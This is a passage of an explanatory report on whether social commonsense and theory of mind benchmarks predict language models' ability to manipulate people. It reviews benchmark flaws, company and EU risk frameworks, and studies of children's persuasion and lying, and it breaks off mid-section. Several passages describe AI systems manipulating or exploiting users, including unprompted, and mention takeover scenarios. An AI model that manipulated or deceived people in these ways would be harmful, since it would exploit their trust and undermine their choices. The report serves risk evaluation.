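# Do social commonsense benchmarks track the capacities that matter for manipulation risk?

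## What the tests measure, what manipulation requires, and what a link would look like

Social commonsense benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, usually multiple choice, about people's likely motives, feelings and reactions in everyday situations. SocialIQA is a well-known example. A typical item describes a scene (a man forgets his sister's birthday and turns up the next day with flowers) and offers a few guesses at what she feels or what he will do next. Researchers give these items to language models and report the share of answers that match the answer key. They often use these benchmarks alongside theory of mind tests, which check whether a model can attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict or explain behaviour, and emotional intelligence tests, which cover recognising, understanding and managing emotions and are scored against expert or majority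 answers.

A model that does well on these tests is not necessarily good at manipulating people. The two skills may be related, since con artists tend to read people well and it is hard to exploit a fear without noticing it first. But the tests require a model to pick the right answer about a character in a story, while manipulation involves getting someone to act, for example by handing over their savings. Only evidence can show whether models that are better at one are also better at the other.

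### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, exploitation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A woman persuades her neighbour to see a dentist, for example, by explaining what the toothache might turn into. Manipulation is influencing a person by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning rather than informing it. A father who sighs about his lonely Christmas whenever his daughter mentions a trip abroad can manipulate her without saying anything false. Deception is causing or sustaining a false belief in someone to get a result, as when a seller winds back the mileage on a used car. Exploitation of users is taking advantage of the needs, weaknesses or attachments of a product's users for gain, to their detriment. A companion app does this if it sends a lonely subscriber a sad message at every attempt to log off because longer sessions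 earn its maker more.

Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. The sighing father is hard to place on this view, since he deceives nobody. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, uses "persuasion" for a loose family of abilities that includes manipulation, deception, relationship-building and capturing attention. Linch is interested in anything that could get people to do what someone else wants, including in an attempted AI takeover, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the method is fair.

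Official definitions do not clearly separate manipulation from persuasion either. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, defines "harmful manipulation" as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", so persuasion counts as one means of manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its level of concern by results: a model reaches it if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and this would reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A model that argued thousands of people out of a false and dangerous belief about medicine would meet the first half of that definition and would be excluded only because of the absence of harm, whatever methods it used.

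A study that records how far people's opinions move measures persuasion in the broad sense, without distinguishing whether the model informed people or tricked them. To call the result manipulation, researchers must also examine how the model changed those opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which Google DeepMind researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, separately recorded whether the model showed specific manipulative cues, and then looked for an association between the two.

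### Five things a manipulator needs

A caller might pose as a bank's fraud department to get a pensioner to move her savings into a "safe" account. At least five conditions must hold for the call to work, and a fixed set of questions tests some of them much better than others.

| What manipulation needs | In the phone call | What a question-and-answer test can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the target's state | The caller hears that she is frightened and that she trusts her bank | Directly: the items are about this |
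| Planning what to say or do | He decides to stress urgency, and to stop her ringing her son | In part, if the items ask which remark would have a given effect |
| Delivering it well | He sounds calm and official, and has an answer when she hesitates | Barely: the model picks an option and composes nothing |
| A disposition or an instruction to do it | He wants the money | No |
| Access to attention and trust | He has her number, a believable story and ten minutes of her time | No |

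Even the first row needs a qualification, because a model that does well on test items could still do badly in a conversation. A test item gives the model a summary written by someone who has already decided which details matter. The caller gets his clues one at a time from a person who may be hiding some, and he can ask questions to get more.

The tests differ most from manipulation in how they handle planning. Researchers use the term "planning theory of mind" to mean choosing actions that will change someone's beliefs and desires, based on an understanding of what those are. A multiple-choice item can test part of this by having the model pick which of four remarks would calm an angry customer, but it cannot show whether the model would have thought of the remark on its own, or what it would do if the customer got angrier.

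Not every manipulator needs all five to the same degree. Someone who sends a million identical phishing emails infers nothing about any particular recipient and relies on a crude guess about people in general. Many are expecting a parcel, and most will open a message about it. The guess can be crude because the email reaches so many people. If much of the risk from language models takes that form, even an excellent test of fine social inference could be of little use for measuring the risk.

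The fourth requirement rests on the distinction between capability, which is what a model can do when asked, and propensity, which is how often it does so unasked. Social commonsense benchmarks test capability. If a developer trains a model to refuse every request to manipulate, and the training leaves its knowledge of people intact, its score will stay the same even though it has become less likely to manipulate anyone. The distinction matters less for misuse, because a scammer or campaigner tells the model to manipulate people and the model only has to comply. When a model manipulates users without being asked, the risk depends mostly on propensity.

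Manipulation requires access to the target, which experiments don't test because experimenters pay participants to sit down and talk. Simon regards persuasiveness as the "easy" part and getting someone's attention as the hard one. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with the price of reaching people included, persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is modest for a technology that produces words almost for free. Laboratory contests suggest that models match or beat professional persuaders, but Linch gives real-world reach enough weight to put current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional, because their visible effects in the world look smaller than the contests would imply.

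The European code sorts the sources of risk in much the same way, into capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (the tools, users and setting a model has). The capabilities include the capacity to manipulate, persuade or deceive and, as a separate item, long-horizon planning. The propensities include a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. The number of end-users and the vulnerability of the social environment fall under affordances and other sources. None of the fourteen kinds of capability listed is the ability to understand what people think and feel, though the list is explicitly non-exhaustive. If that ability adds to the risk, under this scheme it does so through the capacity to manipulate, and that link needs to be shown.

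### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists judge a test by several standards, and three of them matter here. The written part of a driving exam can illustrate them.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written driving exam, for example, may measure knowledge of the rules of the road, or it may measure skill at guessing the right answer from cues such as its length. Criterion validity is whether scores predict an outcome measured separately from the test, such as crashes over the following five years. Incremental validity is whether scores improve prediction beyond what is already known. If an insurer already knows a driver's age and years of experience, the exam score may add nothing to its prediction, even if high scorers crash less.

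A benchmark might measure the understanding of feelings very well even if that understanding has little to do with how much a model can influence people. A badly built test may still predict influence, because its scores and influence both depend on something else.

For language models that something else is general capability, the broad strength that makes some models score higher than others on most benchmarks at once. A stronger model will probably answer more social questions correctly, and it will probably also write more convincing arguments. The two would then rise together even if neither had any bearing on the other, much as shoe size and vocabulary rise together in schoolchildren because both go with age. A simple way to write the problem down, with one data point for each model, is

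influence on people = a + b × (general capability) + c × (social score) + error

Criterion validity requires only that models with higher social scores tend to have more influence. Incremental validity requires that c be reliably above zero, so that of two models with the same general capability, the one with the higher social score tends to influence people more. Partial correlation, which relates two quantities after removing what a third explains, is another way to test this. Suppose, for example, that general capability alone accounts for 60% of the variation among twenty models in how far they shift opinions. If adding the social scores raises this to 61%, a developer who already knows a model's general capability learns almost nothing from the social test, but a rise to 75% would make the test worth running.

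### What would count for a link, and what against

The most direct evidence for a link would come from models that all took the same social test and tried to influence real people under the same conditions. Their test scores would have to predict their measured influence after controlling for general capability. The targets have to be people because a second language model, though much cheaper to use, may make the same mistakes as the persuader in predicting how people react, which would make the persuader look more persuasive than it is.

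Training experiments could give stronger support for a link than any comparison of finished models. If researchers improved one model's social understanding without changing its other abilities, and the model then influenced people more, they would have evidence that the improvement caused the increase, not just that the two are correlated.

The same designs could also produce evidence against a link. Models with equal general capability but different social scores might influence people to the same degree, or training might raise the score without changing influence. If training made a model much more persuasive without changing its social score, that would also count against using the test as a warning sign, because anyone monitoring the score would miss the change.

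Many null results will be weaker evidence against a link than they seem. When nearly all current models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, their scores vary too little to predict manipulation, even if the underlying abilities would predict it. With only a handful of models, a moderate link is hard to distinguish from chance. A model that partly refuses to act as a persuader will also appear weak at persuasion for reasons unrelated to its social understanding.

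Test scores could also be linked to manipulation ability only at the low end. A model that cannot tell an angry customer from a pleased one will struggle to adapt a pitch to either, so a very low score may be decent evidence of limited ability, at least for manipulation tailored to the person. Above some threshold, higher scores might not indicate any greater ability. A comparison ranging from weak old models to strong new ones would then show a high correlation, even though the score would not help distinguish between the models that people worry about.

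### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know whether social commonsense benchmarks track the capacities that matter for manipulation because a set of questions runs in minutes, while an experiment on people requires recruitment, a comparison group and a debriefing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on severe risks, gives frequent model releases as a reason to favour evaluations that scale. Developers who want a more perceptive and kinder assistant may also be training the abilities the tests cover, and would want to know whether this increases the risk of manipulation. Regulators and outside evaluators need to know how far to trust a social score when a company offers it as evidence. They currently have few other quick measures, and Linch judges that AI's persuasive abilities are understood substantially less well than its abilities in cybersecurity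 or mathematics.

### Manipulation in the risk frameworks, late 2026

Google comes closest to treating influence on people as the thing to measure. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. Version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, keeps it as an "exploratory" level among the misuse risks. To reach it, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of interactions in identified high-stakes contexts, and this must be reasonably expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google describes research on the subject as nascent and warns that the level may change substantially. It recommends its lowest protection level for securing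 the model's weights, reasoning that harm from manipulation unfolds more slowly and that society has other defences against it.

For evidence, Google relies on what it calls early warning evaluations, which test specific threat scenarios to show how close a model is to the level. The entry on manipulation doesn't name a particular test. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), an Axios article from when the category was new, reports that a company representative described a new suite of evaluations that included human participants. The experiments of March 2026 show how such evaluations work. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that researchers record each participant's attitude, randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI or to a model under explicit or non-explicit steering, and then measure attitudes again along with behaviour. The experiments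 cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Researchers could check a social benchmark against outcomes of this kind.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first, beta version of its framework, from December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Version 2, of 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion. A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI states that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, but does not go through the criteria one by one. It adds that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It handles them through its rules for model behaviour,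 a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), read the change as a shift away from treating persuasion as a core risk.

Version 2 still covers parts of the subject under other names. The areas OpenAI only researches include long-range autonomy, which covers successful social engineering where a task needs it, and the undermining of safeguards, which covers deception. The "measurable" criterion requires evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This amounts to requiring criterion validity, which a social commonsense benchmark would have to show before it could be used. Version 2 may soon be replaced. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, though cybersecurity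 prompted the rewrite and the report does not mention persuasion.

The European code gives companies less room to leave manipulation out. It is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but those who sign must assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, and optionally propensities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Acceptable evaluation methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something. In a full risk assessment, evaluations must have internal validity (accurate results within the test setting) and external validity (results that can stand in for behaviour outside it). External validity is close to what a psychologist would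 want from a criterion, but the code allows weaker evidence for it. For example, a company may document how the test environment differs from the real world without demonstrating that scores predict anything.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how unsettled the measurement of manipulation is. The undated document, written for the European code and a Californian law, sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. For harmful manipulation, it has no tiers, only a paragraph that describes the approach as exploratory. OpenAI adds that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluations before it. The document is a public summary, so the version sent to European officials may contain more. OpenAI's position is fair for influence operations, which depend heavily on access and scale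 that no test before release can observe. It is weaker for a single conversation that talks someone out of their savings, because much of that danger comes from what the model can do.

Benchmark scores matter most in the code's rule on when a company can skip independent outside evaluation of a given risk. It can do so if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already passed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to that risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The European Commission does not prescribe which benchmarks to use for manipulation. A company that chose a social commonsense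 test would be assuming that a model that scores no higher on questions about people is no better at manipulating them.

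## What the benchmarks ask and what raises a score

A company that cites a social commonsense score to argue that its new model is no better at manipulation needs that score to rise when, and only when, the model gets better at understanding people. But other factors also raise scores on the main tests, some as minor as whether the researchers showed the model all the answer options at once.

### SocialIQA

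*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large benchmark on social situations, with 37,588 questions and three options for each. Paid crowdworkers turned entries from a database of about 24,000 short events into small scenes. In one scene, Alex spills the food she has just made all over the floor, making a huge mess. The question asks what Alex will want to do next, and the options are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess.

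Crowdworkers produced the wrong answers in two ways. They wrote some to be wrong, keeping them close to the right answers in topic and length. The rest were correct answers they had given to a different question about the same scene. For example, a worker asked what Alex needed to do before the spill might write "get ready to eat", which is a wrong answer to what Alex will do next. The second method is meant to avoid the stylistic traces that people tend to leave when they write wrong answers on purpose, which a model can learn to spot.

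Five more workers answered each test question, and the majority choice became the answer key. The researchers threw out questions without a majority. The key therefore records what most crowdworkers expect most people to do.

A reader might choose "mop up" by imagining Alex's annoyance, but a model can choose it without reasoning about Alex at all. The words "spilled", "floor" and "mess" often appear near "mop" in ordinary writing, and people rarely write about running around in spilled food. The item would be more demanding if Alex had left the kitchen before the pan fell, because what Alex does next would then differ from what usually follows a spill.

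Sap and colleagues tested how much such cues help by hiding parts of the questions from BERT-large, the best model they trained. On the development set (the 1,954 questions that most later studies use), it scored 66.0% with the full question, 52.7% without the scene, and 45.5% with only the three options. Guessing would score 33.3%, so the model kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing when given the options alone.

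The problem is more severe in HellaSwag, a related benchmark in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, 2026) deleted the question text or replaced it with filler, and about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. This figure does not apply to SocialIQA, because an early language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of them are nonsense. Training can also encourage models to rely on the answer options. *Social-R1* (2026) presents case studies of small models that matched words among the options after being rewarded only for the correct final answer.

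### From a 20-point gap to the ceiling

People correctly answered 87% of a sample of the development questions and 84% of a sample of the test questions.

| Date | Model | Questions and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT-large, trained on SocialIQA | Test set | 64.5% |
| 2022 | GPT-3, with worked examples in the prompt | Development set, options scored separately | 55% |
| December 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Options scored separately | 51.2% |
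| December 2024 | Llama 3 70B | All options shown together | 72.9% |
| June 2025 | GPT-4 | Full development set | 81% |
| June 2025 | o1-preview | Full development set | 80% |
| June 2025 | o1-preview | Development set without faulty items | 92% |

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) reported the low figure for GPT-3 and concluded that the model lacked social intelligence and that making models larger was probably not the best remedy. By 2021, a model that other researchers had trained on SocialIQA's own questions had already reached 83% on the test set, about the same as people.

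Part of GPT-3's deficit came from the test method. The researchers calculated separately how probable each answer was as a continuation of the question and took the most probable as the model's choice, so GPT-3 was never shown the options together, as a person taking the test is. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, tested later models both ways. Llama 3 70B scored almost 22 points higher when it was shown the options together, although its understanding of people was the same in both runs. With the options shown together, the best models scored about 5 points below people.

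Faulty questions also held scores down. For *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025), two researchers reviewed each of the 1,954 development questions, and the team classed 576 (29.5%) as flawed. The largest group, 361 questions, had problems of meaning, such as a question so vague that several options fit, or an answer that attributed one character's action to another. Others had duplicated options or broken grammar, or described reactions no real person would have. With the flawed questions removed, GPT-4's score rose from 81% to 90% and o1-preview's from 80% to 92%.

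The model's 92% is above the human figure of 87%, but people were tested on a sample that still contained the bad questions, which gives the model an advantage in the comparison. The researchers also treated odd model answers as a sign that a question might be faulty, which may have biased the cleaned set slightly towards questions that models get right.

Palta, Balepur and colleagues had people rate how plausible each answer option was (*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, 2024). In 22.4% of 125 SocialIQA questions, the official answer was not the one people rated highest. A model that always chose the answer people find most plausible would therefore score about 78% on that sample. Because the sample is small, the figure for the full set could be seven points higher or lower. GPT-4 already scores 81% on the full set. Somewhere around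 this level, a model gains more by learning where the answer key differs from people's ratings than by learning about people.

SocialIQA therefore can't separate today's strongest models. GPT-4 and o1-preview score two points apart on the 1,378 cleaned questions, a gap that luck alone could easily produce between two equally good models, and their order reverses on the full set. The questions are also too easy to distinguish the best models, since one with the insight of a gifted therapist and one with the insight of an attentive neighbour would both say that Alex will mop up. Cleaning the benchmark removes noise but doesn't add harder questions, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) found that revised benchmarks, including a filtered SocialIQA, predict performance on other tasks no better than the originals.

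Even a high score on cleaned questions depends to some extent on their wording. Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase every cleaned question five times and found that all the models' scores shifted noticeably. They interpret this as the models relying on particular words. But they checked only 15% of the rephrasings by hand, so some of the shift may come from rephrasings that changed the meaning.

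### False-belief stories

Psychologists designed the false-belief story to separate what is true from what a character thinks is true. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look when she comes back? *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) explains that the answer depends on Sally's mistaken belief, not on where the marble is. Harder versions involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

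ToMi, a benchmark from 2019, uses a program to generate such stories in bulk. In one, Noah and Nathan enter a garden where a banana is in a basket. Nathan leaves, and Noah moves the banana to a suitcase. The question is where Nathan will look for the banana. The program keeps a list of who was present at each move, so the correct answer can be determined without a vote or an expert. The wrong answer is the other container, in this case the suitcase.

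A short rule also gets this item right: if the person in the question left before the object moved, name the first container, and otherwise name the last. The rule fails if Nathan learns of the move some other way, for instance because Noah phones him, although one could say that anything following it has a tiny theory of mind, since it keeps track of who saw what.

GPT-3 had not learned even the rule. In the 2022 tests by Sap and colleagues, it correctly answered 90–100% of the factual questions about ToMi stories but at best 60% of the questions about what characters believed, where guessing gives 50%. It tended to name the object's latest location, whichever character the question was about. In the 2025 audit, o1-preview scored 76% on a new batch of 100 stories, and 86% after the researchers corrected the stories and the marking. The answer key was wrong for 50 of the 600 questions. About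 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct but less specific than the key, such as naming the right room instead of the right container.

Critics had complained about both benchmarks before the audit. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) describes SocialIQA as noisy, with very ambiguous answers, and ToMi as narrow, because all its stories are about objects being moved. It adds that ToMi's long lists of people and places test memory as much as inferring what people think.

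Making small changes to a story is a better way to check whether a model follows the character or recognises the plot. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known dispute. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed tasks of this kind so that the character no longer has a false belief. In one original story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and assumes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 got the original right and the changed version wrong.

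That failure fits the idea that GPT-3.5 was matching a familiar plot. It also fits the weaker idea that a model trained only on text doesn't reliably connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. A model could have that gap and still understand beliefs well.

Newer models do much better on altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including versions of Claude, Grok and DeepSeek's R1. They failed completely on only two kinds of modification. On one of these, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and gave the classic answer, which was no longer right. The paper argues that the model would have had to picture the scene to notice the change. Claude's label suggests that familiarity with the classic task also played a part.

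GPT-5 showed something similar on a harder question. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice leaves her violin in the blue one of four containers, and her sister Beth moves it to the red one while Alice is out. Models had to predict what percentage of people would choose each container. GPT-5 predicted 80–85% for blue, but the real figure was 59–71%. In 46–62% of its reasoning traces, it cited research in which 80–90% of people choose the original container, though those studies mostly used two containers, not four. In only 15–21% did it mention the actual cause of the lower figure, which is that people's own knowledge of where the violin is affects their guess about Alice.

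An ordinary false-belief question would not have shown any of this, because "blue" is the correct answer and GPT-5 would have given it. The percentages are more useful than the answer key to anyone trying to influence people, since roughly a third of the participants did not give the keyed answer.

### Stating a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models say that a person doesn't know about a danger but then expect that person to avoid it. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

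Language models drafted the stories and both possible actions, and three crowdworkers checked each story. All three approved 1,147 of the 3,600 stories. The researchers avoided words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can. The 2026 version of the paper adds GPT-5.

| Model | Says whether the character is aware | Predicts behaviour | Judges behaviour |
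|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing gives 50% in every column. GPT-4o's 15.3% is so far below this that the model must be systematically choosing the wrong answer. It may be judging Mary as though she knew what the reader knows. It may also be taking "was that reasonable?" to mean "is it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?", in which case it is misreading the question more than Mary. The behaviour question doesn't have this second meaning, and GPT-5 still drops 34 points on it.

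The awareness scores in the first column may also be misleading. The character is unaware in every SimpleToM story, so the correct answer to the first question is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would score well without understanding the story. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scores 91.8% on awareness and 22.1% on behaviour, while the three-billion version scores only 62.1% on awareness. It seems unlikely that the smaller model is better at inferring what characters know, so its higher awareness score may reflect a bias towards "no".

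Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness closes much of the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reaches 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to think step by step helps less, because the steps may leave out the character's point of view. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake, which the neighbour cannot see.

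*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) repeated the test in October on three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's state of knowledge in 99.4% of cases and predicted the behaviour in 28.9%, or 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. The results probably differ because the teams extracted and scored the answers differently. Both studies found a gap between recognition and prediction, but its size is not fixed.

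The gap between explicit and applied questions also varies between benchmarks. Saxena and colleagues found gaps from −0.8 to 8.5 points on OpenToM, whose questions cover characters' attitudes and then beliefs that take several steps to infer. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change over time, one model did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. A large gap on SimpleToM therefore doesn't prove that a model is generally unable to use what it can state. Saxena and colleagues also point out that the success of reminders doesn't prove the model had the skill all along, since a reminder also directs the model's attention.

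In a 2025 position paper on theory of mind benchmarks, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that agent. They found that open models could predict a partner's behaviour well and still adapt to it poorly, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. Only interactive tasks can test functional theory of mind. The three SimpleToM questions don't test it, because the model never has to interact with Mary.

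The reminder results matter more for manipulation risk than the unaided scores. A scammer can easily tell a model to write down what the target knows before it drafts a message, and a developer can build the same step into an agent. A poor unaided score on SimpleToM is therefore weak reassurance about what the model could do with a reminder.

### Emotional intelligence tests

Tests of emotional intelligence were made for people, often for use in research or at work. In an invented example of the usual form, Priya spends months on a report, and her manager presents it as his own. The test-taker chooses whether she is most likely to feel angry, relieved, proud or bored. In a second kind of item, the test-taker chooses what someone should do, for example whether a friend should help Priya plan a talk with the manager, change the subject, or tell her to forget it. Test developers write the wrong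 options to sound like things people really feel or do. They decide which answer is correct by asking experts on emotion, taking the most common response, or applying a psychological theory of which events cause which feelings.

Again, knowing how such episodes usually go is enough to answer the item. Much fiction and workplace advice describes employees whose bosses take credit for their work, and those employees are generally angry. The item gives no information about whether Priya would tend to shrug it off, so answering it doesn't require modeling her mind in particular.

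In the best-known study, Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 write new items for each test and gave the old and new versions to 467 people, who found them about equally difficult.

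The models' 25-point lead over people could come from knowing the expert or majority view, which the tests score as correct, rather than from understanding emotions better. A model trained on a vast amount of text is very well placed to know that view. A person who answers from experience of an unusual family loses marks whenever that experience departs from it. The new test items ChatGPT-4 wrote are somewhat stronger evidence of understanding, because writing a plausible wrong option takes more than recognising a right one, but they too could come from a thorough knowledge of convention.

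These tests also give credit for the considerate response. No item requires picking the remark that would make Priya feel most alone, or most dependent on the person talking to her. But comforting people and harming them draw on much of the same knowledge, since anyone who knows what would calm an angry colleague has a fair idea of what would provoke one. If emotional intelligence scores are informative about manipulation, it is because of this overlap.

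### What good answers on new items are worth

The audits show that scores can rise without better social understanding, but they don't show that models have none, and the more recent results make that claim hard to defend. A model that merely matched plots would fail most altered false-belief stories, and the reasoning models tested in January 2026 failed completely on only two kinds. A habit of saying "no" can't explain o1-preview's 84.1% on SimpleToM's behaviour questions, because both options describe an action. GPT-4's results on Kosinski's new tasks also suggest some social understanding, though GPT-3.5's trouble with the transparent bag is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

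The shortcuts may be useful outside the test. A mass phishing email needs only a rough guess about people in general, and scores against SocialIQA's majority answer key are a reasonable measure of how well a model knows typical reactions. They are a much worse measure of whether it can work out what one frightened pensioner believes about a caller.

Unlike SocialIQA scores, which converged years ago, SimpleToM scores still differ widely between strong models. They also don't simply follow general capability, since o1-preview beats the later GPT-5 by almost 20 points on behaviour. A developer might therefore learn something new from the test. But its stories and answers have been public since 2024, so a new model that does well may have seen them in training. Evaluators who want to rule this out will have to write new stories and keep them private.

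## Do such tests predict manipulation in people?

Psychologists have long given people tests like these and compared their scores with how they persuade, lie and treat others. Young children who score higher make somewhat better arguments and lie somewhat more. Manipulative adults don't usually score higher than other adults, and on several measures they score slightly lower.

Most of the studies report a correlation (r), which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

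### Persuasion in children

In most experiments on children's persuasion, a child wants something from a parent or has to persuade a puppet. Bartsch and London asked children aged 4 to 12 to choose the argument most likely to get a mother to buy a pet or a toy. Slaughter and colleagues had children aged 3 to 8 argue with a puppet that refused to eat its broccoli and gave a reason each time. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) recounts that children with better theory of mind chose arguments that suited the mother's views in the first study and gave the puppet a greater number of different arguments in the second. *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument* similarly reports that, among 253 children aged 4 to 8, understanding of false beliefs predicted whether they took the parent's beliefs into account.

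*Nimble negotiators* (Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman, 2018) used unscripted conversations with 167 children aged 3 to 12, some deaf or autistic. Informative, high-level arguments became more common with age in every group. Children who understood that people can hide their emotions produced a wider variety of arguments.

Barajas and her colleagues ran their own experiment with 143 children aged 6 to 12. Each child imagined being at a friend's birthday party with one slice of cake left, and had up to three tries at persuading the friend's mother to hand it over. Theory of mind scores correlated with persuasion scores at about 0.26. The emotion tasks accounted for this, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation for the belief tasks was 0.08, which could easily be chance.

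Lonigro's earlier study of 8- to 11-year-olds found the opposite. Children's scores on stories about beliefs predicted the quality of their arguments, but their scores on stories about emotions did not. Barajas and colleagues suggest that most of the children in their own study already understood beliefs well enough to persuade, so only emotional understanding made a difference. That would fit the idea that scores matter only up to a threshold. But these children averaged only 2.3 points out of 7 on the belief tasks, which hardly shows mastery, even though some of the missing points were for explaining their reasoning and low scorers may have understood more than they said.

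A bigger problem with the persuasion scores is that the researchers graded the arguments themselves, and no mother decided whether to give up the cake. They gave more points to arguments about the listener and about mental states. Flattery such as "you are an excellent cook" earned top marks for quality. A child who said there would be no dinner at home got half marks, though that argument would persuade many mothers. Since the grading rewards attention to other people's minds, some correlation with theory of mind is built in.

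The emotion tasks also predicted the number of different arguments children used, which is a fairer measure. Each extra point on the tasks was associated with about 0.18 more arguments, out of a possible three. The analysis adjusted for age but not for how well the children spoke, so children who spoke better may have done better on the emotion tasks and also used more arguments.

### Lying in children

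Studies of lying are better evidence because they observe what children do. In *Lying and Theory of Mind*, Lee and Imuta (2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. By a rough calculation, 57% of children in the upper half for theory of mind would also be in the upper half for lying, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

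Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, tested whether learning theory of mind causes children to lie. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed, then said where it was. The experimenter always chose the cup the child pointed to, so a child could win only by lying. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the team selected 42 children of about three who had told the truth all ten times, and randomly assigned them to six sessions on either theory of mind or quantities. In the theory of mind sessions, a child would open a pencil box, find no pencils, and work out what somebody else would expect to find in it.

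After the training, these children lied in about 6 of 10 rounds, while the control group lied in fewer than 2, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2015). The difference lasted more than a month.

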